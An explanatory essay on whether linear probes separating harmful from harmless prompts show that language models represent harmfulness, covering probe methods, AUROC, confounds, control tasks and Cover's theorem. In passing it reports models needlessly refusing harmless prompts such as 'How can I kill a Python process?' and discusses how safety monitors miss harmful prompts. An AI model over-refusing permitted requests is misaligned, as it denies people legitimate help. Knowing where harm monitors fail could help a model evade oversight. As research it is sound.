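# Does linear separability of harmful and harmless prompts show that language models represent harmfulness?

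## The finding and its rival explanations

A large language model continues a prompt by repeatedly computing which word is likely to come next and adding one. In the process it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, which researchers can record. When they record these numbers for a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones, a very simple classifier can usually tell the two groups apart almost without error. Researchers call such groups linearly separable because a flat boundary in the space of those numbers separates them. The result is easy to reproduce, and many papers cite it as evidence that the model represents harmfulness, or even that it "knows" when a request is harmful.

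Linear separability alone does not show that language models represent harmfulness. The harmful and harmless prompts in the usual datasets also differ in wording, punctuation, how alarming they sound and whether the model will refuse them, and a classifier could use any of these differences and score just as well. Further tests support a weaker claim, that activations in several models carry some information related to harm beyond the words of the prompt and the model's refusal. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that linear classifiers trained on activations beat a classifier given only the text, though the margin varied considerably across test sets and they also flagged many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found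 the separation almost unchanged in models whose refusal mechanism other developers had removed.

### How a prompt becomes activations

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. At this stage the vector for "kill" is the same in every prompt. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the model Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a small neural network (the MLP) transforms the result, and the layer adds both outputs to the vector that was already there:

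activation after the layer = activation before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The running sum is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is called an activation, which consists of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt. Most studies therefore use that activation. Others pool several positions. Tsatsos averages the activations of the last eight tokens, and Llorente-Saguer takes the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt.

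The finding is harder to interpret in instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and usually to refuse some. These models normally receive a prompt inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model produces the first word of its reply from the last token of this template. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) chose the last input token because its activation should reflect both how the model understands the query and how it will respond. The activation is therefore informative, but it is hard to tell which of the two a difference in it reflects.

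### Linear probes and difference-of-means directions

Each prompt is now a point *x* in a space with thousands of dimensions, and each point has a label, harmful or harmless. A linear probe gives every coordinate a weight and adds an offset:

score = *w*·*x* + *b*

A positive score means "harmful" and a negative one "harmless". In a two-dimensional example with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, a prompt at (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and is classified as harmful, while a prompt at (0, 2) scores −3 and is classified as harmless. Training finds the *w* and *b* that best fit the labels, usually by logistic regression or with a support vector machine, and does not change the language model. The score depends only on where *x* lies along *w*.

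A difference-of-means direction needs no training beyond two averages:

*d* = mean activation of harmful prompts − mean activation of harmless prompts

Researchers usually rescale *d* to length one and score a prompt by how far its activation extends along it. If both classes have the same spread around their averages, and that spread is equal in all directions, *d* is also the direction given by Fisher's linear discriminant, the classical optimum. Estimating *d* takes little data; in Llorente-Saguer's experiments, it stopped improving at about 50 examples per class.

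Either vector may be called a "harmfulness direction", but that name comes from the labels on the prompts and does not show what the direction encodes. The same method gives a direction for any two groups of prompts whose average activations differ, such as long and short prompts, or questions and commands.

### Scoring a probe

The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe gives three harmful prompts the scores 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts the scores 0.6, −0.3 and −1.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

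Accuracy, by contrast, requires a threshold. With the threshold at zero, the probe gets five of the six prompts right, or 83%. If all six scores rise by 1.5, as might happen with prompts from a different source, the ranking doesn't change and the AUROC is still 0.89. But every score is above zero, so the probe classifies every prompt as harmful and accuracy falls to 50%. A probe can therefore keep a good AUROC on new data while its accuracy at the old threshold drops to chance.

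A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss many harmful prompts when false alarms have to be rare. Llorente-Saguer's difference-of-means direction had an average AUROC of 0.975, but caught only 71% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A direction optimised for ranking had an AUROC only 0.007 higher and caught 80%. ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier with nine billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same prompts and caught 30%. Someone building a monitor needs the detection rate, but AUROC is the more natural figure for studying what a model represents, since it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

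### The standard experiment

The harmful prompts come from a set such as AdvBench, a list of direct harmful instructions, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Llorente-Saguer's version is typical in design and more careful than most. He fits a direction at every layer on 100 prompts from each source, uses another 50 from each to choose the layer, and tests on prompts used in neither step. Across twelve small models from four families, the optimised direction separated the AdvBench test prompts from the Alpaca ones with an average AUROC of 0.992.

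The finding also holds in larger models. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines on instruction-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters. They paired one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset and held out a fifth of the prompts. Accuracy on the held-out prompts was consistently above 98%.

Many experimenters read a middle layer, reasoning that the earliest layers still mostly reflect individual tokens and the last ones are already forming a prediction of the next word. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for this. They trained classifiers on the last token at every layer and got roughly chance accuracy before the first layer, where that token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. Accuracy approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% a few layers later. When they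 translated activations into words, the middle layers of chat models gave words with a positive or negative tone, and the later layers gave the opening words of an answer or a refusal. Layers chosen using data also tend to be in the middle or somewhat later. For Llama-3.1-8B, Tsatsos's procedure picked layers between 12 and 23 of 32, and for the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B it nearly always picked 17 to 19.

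The choice of layer often makes little difference. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 97.9% after the first layer, 99.6% in the middle and 99.5% at the end. Llorente-Saguer found similarly flat profiles in three model families. In the fourth, Qwen2.5, AUROC was below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20 of 24, so a researcher who chose the middle layer by habit would have missed the separation. The 97.9% accuracy after the first layer makes the result harder to interpret as recognition of harm, because a single layer can pick up telltale words in a prompt but allows little processing of what the request is for.

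### How separation came to be read as a concept of harm

Researchers used probes for other purposes before applying them to harmfulness. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that used probes to look for sentence length, syntactic categories and other linguistic properties. They caution that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

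The interpretation that models represent harmfulness goes back at least to *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). They took 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 64 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and computed a direction from the paired differences in Vicuna-13B's activations. The direction classified held-out instructions with over 90% accuracy, even when they added jailbreaks, pieces of text that get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. They concluded that the model had "a consistent internal concept of harmfulness". This is a better argument than separability alone, because the direction still classified requests as harmful when the model answered many of them. But it doesn't rule out wording as the explanation, since the two groups of instructions came from different sources.

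Two studies from 2024 influenced much of the later work. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove differences in format by having a language model write pairs of "How to" questions around the same verb, such as "How to construct a false narrative to deceive others?" and "How to construct a sturdy bridge over a river?" They also matched the two groups for length (14.0 and 13.8 tokens on average). In eight chat models, a straight line in a two-dimensional projection of the activations still largely separated the groups, although the words after the verb also differed. Zhou and colleagues found that separation was about as good in base models, which have only learned to predict text, as in the corresponding chat models, and inferred that models learn ethical concepts before any safety training. But their harmful prompts came from three published benchmarks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the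 harmless ones, so a probe that separated prompts by their source would have done equally well.

Researchers still make this inference. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) ask whether the model already knows when content is harmful, and conclude from their classifiers' success that its activations contain safety information in linearly separable form. But their classifier was a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters, which can draw curved boundaries, so the experiment did not test linearity. Linear separation is also not unique to harm. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found that six scientific topics were linearly separable in eleven models. AdvBench and Alpaca may therefore separate cleanly partly because they cover different topics.

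### Four explanations of the same result

The simplest explanation is that the probe detects surface features of the text, which can be identified without understanding the request. Every AdvBench prompt in Llorente-Saguer's data ended in a full stop, against 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts, and a classifier that used only the closing punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. A probe that relied on this feature could score "Give three tips for staying healthy." as harmful because of its full stop. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything, but vocabulary and phrasing are harder to remove.

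The probe may instead detect whether a prompt looks harmful. Unlike punctuation, this depends on what the words commonly mean, but not on what the person is asking for. The standard example is "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. A probe that detects apparent harm would give it a high score.

A third possibility is that the activations predict whether the model will refuse. Safety training teaches a model to begin certain replies with an apology, and a probe on the last token may detect that the model is preparing such a reply. Zheng and colleagues label the question "How to construct a false narrative to deceive others?" harmful, but if a model readily answers it, a probe for refusal would give it a low score.

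Finally, the probe may track harmfulness itself, meaning whether answering would help someone do harm. To test this, we can use a prompt that is harmful but doesn't sound harmful, and that the model does not refuse, such as "My grandmother signs whatever I give her. How do I word the transfer of her house?" Only a probe that tracks harmfulness should score it high. Whether such a probe would show that the model *represents* harmfulness depends partly on whether the model uses the information.

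The table gives the score expected under each explanation, using the closing full stop to represent surface features. The scores are for a model that answers the last four prompts.

| Prompt | Closing full stop | Appearance of harm | Coming refusal | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AdvBench instruction | high | high | high | high |
| Typical Alpaca instruction | low | low | low | low |
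| "Give three tips for staying healthy." | high | low | low | low |
| "How can I kill a Python process?" | low | high | low | low |
| "How to construct a false narrative to deceive others?" | low | high | low | high |
| The question about the grandmother's house | low | low | low | high |

The standard experiment uses only prompts like those in the top two rows, where the columns agree. Testing on held-out prompts shows that the probe has not simply memorised its training examples, but it does not help us choose between the columns, because the held-out prompts come from the same two sources and have the same coincidences.

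Zheng and colleagues' figures show how closely refusal can coincide with harmfulness. Without added safety instructions, llama-2-chat complied with none of their 100 harmful questions and refused 4 of the 100 harmless ones. A probe that detected refusal perfectly, with no access to harmfulness, would therefore agree with the harmfulness labels on 196 of 200 prompts. That is 98% accuracy, about the level the literature reports as success. In the same study, mistral-instruct-v0.1 complied with 65 of the harmful questions and refused none of the harmless ones, so the same probe would agree with the labels on only 135 of 200 prompts.

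### The benchmarks

Telling the explanations apart takes prompts from the lower rows of the table, and some of the public datasets supply them:

- AdvBench contains 520 direct harmful instructions.
- HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests made for testing whether models refuse; Llorente-Saguer uses its 200 standard ones.
- BeaverTails contains about 364,000 question–answer pairs with labels for 14 kinds of harm. As Khatri and colleagues note, it evaluates the harmfulness of the response, so its label can be a poor guide to the question.
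- Alpaca contains general-purpose instructions with, for the most part, no bearing on safety.
- XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 unsafe prompts written as contrasts to them, so that "How can I kill a Python process?" stands against "How can I kill a person?"
- OR-Bench tests for needless refusals; Tsatsos uses 1,319 of its prompts that sound harmful but carry a "safe" label, and 655 that carry a "toxic" one. Both labels come from the benchmark's own moderation procedure.

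## Deciding what would count as representing harmfulness

The rival explanations make different predictions only if the researcher has said in advance which property the probe is supposed to find. Suppose a probe gives "How can I kill a Python process?" a high score. Someone who had claimed only that "the model represents harmfulness" can reply that the model has a looser notion of harm that includes violent vocabulary, and then no result could count against the claim. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the same problem in research on linear representations generally. The usual hypothesis is that networks represent *some* features as directions in activation space. Counterexamples never refute it, because its defenders can always say that the hypothesis didn't cover the feature in question.

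Their remedy is to fix the model, the place where the activations come from, the feature and the set of prompts before testing. The claim is then that weights *W* and an offset *b* exist for which

average loss of (*W*·activation + *b*) against the label ≤ ε

For example, the claim might be that a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token after layer 16 can separate the safe prompts in XSTest from the unsafe ones, misclassifying at most 5% of them. Here the loss is the error rate and ε is 0.05. If the best probe anyone can train gets 12% of the prompts wrong, the claim is probably false.

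How researchers define a feature can by itself determine whether a probe finds it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A researcher who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly. Something similar could happen with harm if a model encoded more clearly whether a request breaks its developer's rules than whether answering would hurt someone.

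Some papers justify linear probes by citing mathematical arguments for why networks form linear representations. Lee and colleagues point out that these arguments cover only the last layer, whereas most harm probes use a middle layer.

### Harding's three criteria

Specifying the feature and the prompts makes the claim testable, but does not settle whether a successful probe has found a representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into tests on a network's activations. On her account, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the rest of the network uses that information to perform a task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent a given input. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than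 a strict definition.

**Information.** This criterion is easy to meet. Harding measures information as the drop in uncertainty about the label once we know the activation:

information = *H*(label) − *H*(label | activation)

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, there is one bit of uncertainty about a prompt's label. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes, cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A loss of 0.1 bits on a large held-out set therefore shows that the activations carry at least about 0.9 bits of information about the label. But this is information about the labels in that particular dataset, and with AdvBench and Alpaca it could equally be information about whether a prompt ends with a full stop. The text of a prompt also carries at least as much information about the label as any activation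 computed from it, yet we would not normally say that a text file represents the harmfulness of its contents.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding would remove that information and see whether the output gets worse in a way that fits the property. The intervention has to make every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Suppose we ask a model whether "How to construct a false narrative to deceive others?" is a harmful request, and it gives "yes" a probability of 95%. If the model relies on information about harmfulness to answer, removing that information should push "yes" and "no" towards 50% each. If the model starts producing ungrammatical sentences instead, the intervention has probably damaged something else.

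Harding ties use to a particular task, so a claim that a model represents harmfulness has to name the task. A model might use information about harmfulness when deciding whether to refuse a request but not when a user asks whether the request is harmful. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps with any route through the city. By that standard, a direction that affected only refusals would be a poor candidate for a representation of harmfulness, because harmfulness also bears on when to add a warning or how to moderate a forum.

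Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To check, we would change the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, without changing anything else. If the model then accepts the sentence, the original activation misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb.

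Suppose a model refuses to answer "How can I kill a Python process?" The question's activation resembles those of harmful requests, and the later layers process it as a harmful request. Suppose we then shift the activation to the harmless side without changing what it encodes about the topic. If the model now explains how to stop the program, that supports the view that it had misrepresented a harmless prompt as harmful. A high probe score alone would not show this. If the model answers the question normally despite the high score, the probe may have misclassified the prompt.

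However, the activation might correctly encode that the prompt contains a violent word, and the model might tend to refuse such prompts. The activation would then misrepresent nothing, yet shifting it would still fix the output. Even testing prompts that have violent wording without harm, or harm without violent wording, may not settle whether the activation represents harmfulness or violent wording. Harding allows that when two properties are correlated in the training data and no intervention can change one without the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent, and this could be true of harmfulness.

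Yetman would drop this criterion because errors in a representation need not lead to failures in behaviour. A map that shows only the highways correctly will still serve a driver who stays on them. This is a reasonable objection to making misrepresentation part of a definition, but mistakes on harmless prompts are still some of the most useful evidence for testing a harm probe, because the rival explanations predict different results on those prompts.

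### Is decodable information enough?

Some researchers use a weaker criterion. Neuroscientists train the same kinds of classifier on recordings of brain activity, and *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) quotes two of them as defining a property as "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of the neurons' activity gives its value. They reason that the information is ready for use because a single downstream neuron could compute such a combination in one step. This reasoning applies fairly naturally to transformers, where attention and the MLP both begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) presents a related philosophical argument that if representing is a matter of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. On this permissive view, the standard experiment already shows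 that the model represents whatever the labels measure.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In one study they discuss, a classifier identified the direction of visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from area V5/MT+, even though V5/MT+ specialises in motion. Classifiers can also miss information that the brain represents. In macaques, researchers could not decode the identity of a face from brain scans of regions whose individual neurons strongly represent it. Successful decoding therefore depends on the classifier and the recordings as well as on the brain.

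Part of this reply is weaker for language models, because researchers can record a model's activations exactly, whereas a brain scan blurs together the activity of many neurons. But a linear probe, like a classifier trained on brain scans, still uses any information that helps it predict the labels, and what counts as decodable still depends on the classifier. A large nonlinear classifier like the one Khatri and colleagues trained might recover labels that no linear probe can recover from the same activations.

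Ritchie and colleagues also describe a check that could easily be adapted to language models. In an experiment on shape recognition, a classifier could decode a shape's category from activity in two visual regions of the brain, but decoding was more accurate when the person answered correctly in only one of them. A similar test could compare a probe's accuracy on prompts the model judges correctly with its accuracy on prompts the model misjudges. Equal accuracy would suggest that the model's judgement does not depend on the signal the probe detects. Higher accuracy on the correctly judged prompts would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the probe's signal might merely be correlated with the one the model uses.

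The permissive definition is coherent, but under it "the model represents harmfulness" means little more than "a linear probe can recover the labels". People who say a model represents harmfulness usually want to infer something about what the model does with the information, and decodability does not support that inference. It is safer to call the labels "decodable" when a probe can recover them.

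### A ladder of claims

"The model represents harmfulness" can mean at least five things. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a paper on whether models represent options they do not choose, matches each experimental comparison with the conclusion it permits. The table does the same for harmfulness and adds a result that would count against each claim.

| Claim, from weakest to strongest | Test that bears on it | Result that would count against it |
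|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can recover harm labels from the activations. | Held-out prompts; the same probe with random labels and on an untrained network | The probe does no better than these controls. |
| It can do so beyond surface features. | Text-only baseline; prompts matched in wording and format; harmless prompts that sound harmful | A classifier given only the text does as well, or the probe flags prompts for their alarming words. |
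| The signal differs from refusal. | Prompts where harm and refusal disagree; models that do not refuse | The score follows refusal wherever the two disagree. |
| The model uses the signal when judging harm. | Steering and ablation while the model answers questions about harm | Its judgements stay the same, or its output changes in unrelated ways. |
| The signal covers harm in general. | Training on some categories of harm and testing on others | The probe falls to chance on the new categories. |

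Passing the test for a stronger claim does not guarantee that the weaker claims hold. A model might judge harm partly by how alarming the words are. Removing a direction for alarming words would then change its judgements, and the test for use would succeed even though the signal was only about wording. So a steering result can't replace a text-only baseline. A probe could also work on every category of harm in a dataset because the same people wrote all the harmful prompts in the same style.

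Negative results can also be inconclusive. Sion trained a probe to identify the path a model had not chosen in a simple symbolic environment. The probe got both members of a matched pair right 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. Sion did not conclude that the model lacked a representation of that path, because the failure might reflect the probe or the size of the experiment. Barez and colleagues note a similar problem with ablation, where removing a direction may leave a model's performance intact because another part of the activation holds the same information.

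### What the harm label measures

All five claims refer to harm, but an experimenter has only labels, which come from different sources. In the standard experiment, each prompt's label is the name of the dataset it came from. Other benchmarks have more careful labels, but these do not all measure the same thing.

XSTest's labels reflect how a well-calibrated model should behave, which is to answer the safe prompts and, in most applications, refuse the unsafe ones. If a model always behaved this way, its refusals would match the labels, so only the prompts it handles wrongly can be used to tell whether a probe is tracking harmfulness or refusal.

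OR-Bench's labels depend on which prompts language-model moderators flag. A probe that matches these labels has learned to predict the moderators' outputs, including their errors. If the moderators and the model under study were trained on similar data, they may treat harmless prompts as harmful because of the same words, and the probe would be scored as correct when it repeats that error.

Human annotators may mark a request as harmful merely because they disapprove of it. For example, a request for a crude joke about a politician might offend many annotators even if the joke would injure nobody.

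None of these labels quite measures whether answering would help someone do harm. One way to make that precise is expected harm:

expected harm = probability of misuse × damage the answer would add

When a request's risk depends on context, its harmfulness can differ from how a policy treats it. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse all requests to get past a phone's lock screen, and to answer questions about ordinary phone settings. One user writes, "I work at a women's refuge. A client wants me to check her phone for tracking apps, but she has forgotten the passcode. How do I get in?" Another asks, "How do I turn on location sharing on my girlfriend's phone?" Under the policy, the model refuses the first request and answers the second.

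Now suppose that one in 1,000 people who send the first message are lying, and that one in 20 who send the second want to follow a partner without her consent. If misuse would do the same damage in both cases, the second request has 50 times the expected harm of the first. A probe trained on the policy's labels could still score the refuge worker's request higher. Its AUROC on this pair would then be 1 by those labels, even though it ranked the two requests in the wrong order by expected harm.

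To find out which of the two a probe tracks, we can keep the request the same and change the context. The question about location sharing might come with "She's going hiking alone and asked me to set it up" or with "I don't want her to notice." Both versions comply with the policy because they ask about an ordinary setting. A probe that tracks the policy should therefore give both a low score, while one that tracks expected harm should score the second higher. We can't observe expected harm directly, but people can often agree on which of two versions is riskier, and that is enough to test whether the probe ranks them correctly.

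## Checking the separation against random labels and untrained networks

A linear probe's perfect accuracy on its training prompts is no evidence that the model represents harmfulness. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate a few hundred prompts under almost any labels, including random ones. Accuracy on new prompts is better evidence, but it can still come from something as simple as the words in the prompt. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels or on the activations of a network with random weights.

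### Cover's counting result

Suppose we have *N* points in *d* dimensions and label each one harmful or harmless. There are 2^*N* ways to do this. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of these labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate:

*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [(*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *d*−1)]

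Here (*n* choose *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* things out of *n*, which is zero when *k* is larger than *n*. The points must be in general position, meaning that any *d* or fewer of them are linearly independent. A probe with an offset *b* has one more number to adjust, so we replace *d* with *d* + 1.

For three points in a plane that are not all on one line, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, so a straight line can produce all eight labellings. For four points, it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the four points are the corners of a square, a line cannot produce the two labellings in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and the two diagonal pairs have different labels.

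The proof, as Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, presents it, adds one point at a time. If some boundary that produces an existing labelling can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, and that labelling becomes two. Otherwise it remains one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is *C*(*N*, *d*−1), and therefore

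*C*(*N*+1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d*−1)

Applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

For 200 training prompts and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the sum includes every binomial coefficient for 199, so it equals 2^199. Doubling it gives 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60, which is every possible labelling. We can also show this directly. A vector *w* separates the prompts if *w*·*x* is +1 for each prompt labelled harmful and −1 for each prompt labelled harmless. Finding *w* means solving 200 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. This is always possible if the activations are linearly independent, so a perfect boundary would exist even if we labelled the prompts by tossing a coin.

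With enough prompts, most labellings are no longer linearly separable. Half of all labellings are separable when there are twice as many prompts as adjustable weights, which here means 8,194 prompts. Nearly all are separable at 7,500 prompts and almost none at 9,000. Perfect separation of 20,000 training prompts would therefore show that the labels were related to the activations, but the experiments described so far often used only a few hundred.

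Cover also asks whether the training points determine the label of a new one. With no more points than dimensions, they never do, because some boundaries that fit the training labels put the new point on one side and some put it on the other. Even with 16,384 randomly labelled prompts, four for each dimension, about a third of new prompts would remain ambiguous. In practice, points of the same class may cluster together, and training tends to put the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes. Both help, but Cover's calculation deliberately leaves them out.

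A probe can do well on new prompts only if the labels correspond to some structure in the activations, so any claim about what activations contain requires at least above-chance accuracy on held-out prompts. A probe trained on coin-toss labels for 200 prompts would get all 200 right but only about half of any new ones. With 100 held-out prompts, any accuracy between roughly 40% and 60% is consistent with chance.

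### Control tasks and selectivity

Good held-out accuracy may still reflect the probe more than the activations, since a powerful probe can learn to compute a property from simpler information. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags applied to each word, using the word's activation in ELMo, a language model that predates most of today's transformers. Words recur, so a probe could do well by memorising that "dog" is usually a noun, without using any information ELMo had computed about the sentence's grammar.

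For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared, in training and test sentences alike, so "dog" might count as a preposition throughout. Grammar is no help with such labels. The probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorise the tag that goes with it. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

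A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The nonlinear probe could learn random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Giving it far fewer hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual method for limiting what such probes can learn, did not reliably help.

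These results are a good reason to prefer linear probes in research on harm. They also show that a linear probe can memorise a lot, since it got 71% of the meaningless tags right.

However, control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure. Other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the mistaken assumption that activations cannot contain the answers to a random task. The control tags depend on word identity, which activations do contain. High control accuracy therefore means that the probe and the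 activations together make word identity easy to use.

### Why shuffled labels say little about prompts

Researchers usually apply this idea to prompts by randomly shuffling the "harmful" and "harmless" labels. But a prompt, unlike a word, normally appears only once, so although the probe can memorise the random labels of its training prompts, this doesn't help it label the test prompts. Its test accuracy is about 50% whatever information the activations contain. If accuracy on the real labels is 98%, selectivity will be about 48 points.

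A probe that detected only the closing full stop would pass this check easily. In Llorente-Saguer's data, before he removed the punctuation, that probe would have got nearly every real label right. With shuffled labels, its accuracy would fall to 50% because the full stop would no longer predict the label. Its selectivity would be almost 50 points, as high as that of a probe that had found harmfulness. Hewitt and Liang note that their control tasks differ from this kind of shuffling because they randomise by word, not by example. Barez and colleagues omit this distinction when they describe a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", and they then treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property.

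Recent papers on other topics use shuffled labels in this way. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) studied whether models can tell when a user's stated preference applies to a request. Its probes fell to an AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer when retrained on random labels, a check for which the paper cites Hewitt and Liang. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a three-way probe averaged 33.2% accuracy on shuffled labels, compared with 69–91% on the real ones across 13 models. The paper concludes that performance depends on "meaningful evidence-state labels", but the result shows only that the real labels were related to something in the activations. This would also be true if the labels were related to text length.

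*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) interprets the same check more carefully. It treats shuffling the training labels as a test of whether performance depends on the match between labels and activations, rather than on the balance of labels or the fitting procedure. It also adds a separate classifier that uses only short strings of characters from the input, to find out what the text alone would predict.

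A control with shuffled labels is still worth running because it can expose mistakes in the procedure. Suppose a researcher tries all 32 layers and reports the one with the best score on 100 test prompts. Chance scores vary by about five points from one layer to the next, so the best of 32 could approach 60% even with random labels, and the control would reveal this.

A control label can test whether a probe could be relying on surface features only if the label follows something that recurs in both the training and the test prompts, such as an opening word, an ending or a source. In an invented set of 1,000 prompts, 20 different words each start 50 prompts. For ten of the words, 90% of the prompts are harmful, compared with 10% for the other ten. A probe trained on half of the prompts gets 98% of the real labels right on the other half.

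| How we assign the control labels | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| At random to each prompt | 50% | 48 points |
| At random to each opening word | 96% | 2 points |
| By shuffling the real labels among prompts with the same opening word | 90% | 8 points |

The second row is the closest equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task. A control accuracy of 96% would mean that the probe can detect opening words almost as easily as it can recover the harm labels, but it would not prove that the original probe used opening words. The third row measures how accurate the original probe could have been using opening words alone. Shuffling the labels within each group, in both the training and test sets, keeps the share of harmful prompts for every opening word and destroys all other connections between prompt and label. A probe can then score 90% by learning which opening words usually go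 with harm, so at least eight points of the original probe's accuracy came from something else.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used both designs in a study of reasoning, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer at once, and trained probes to predict which activations would produce the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could have done well just by estimating position. Across 25 tasks, the real probes on Llama-3.1-8B averaged an AUROC of 0.836. Control probes reached 0.615 when every position had its own random label, and 0.552 when the real labels were shuffled within each position. Position therefore explains little of the probes' success, which shuffling labels across all activations could not have shown.

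In the standard harm experiment, shuffling labels within each source changes nothing, because all the labels within a source are the same. Control accuracy therefore equals real accuracy and selectivity is zero, so no control on these data can separate harm from source. With four harmful and four harmless sources, we could instead label two of each "A" and the rest "B". If a probe learned this arbitrary grouping with 98% accuracy, the same accuracy on the harm labels could also come from recognising the sources.

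### Networks with random weights

We can also test what a probe can do without learned concepts by training the same probe on the activations of an untrained network. This network has the same architecture as the model but random weights, and it receives the same prompts. It cannot have learned what harm is, or even what any word means, so whatever the probe recovers must come from the prompts themselves and the way the architecture combines tokens.

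That can be a lot. An untrained transformer still gives each token its own vector, and attention with random weights still mixes the vectors of earlier tokens into the last one. Suppose, as a simplification, that the last activation is just the average of the token vectors *e*₁ to *e*ₙ. A linear probe's score is then

*w*·(*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)/*n* + *b* = (*w*·*e*₁ + … + *w*·*e*ₙ)/*n* + *b*

so each word adds its own fixed amount to the score. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, and this lets training set the amounts for hundreds of telltale words almost independently. The probe becomes a word-counting classifier. A real untrained transformer mixes its tokens less evenly, but enough information about the words can survive for the same thing to happen.

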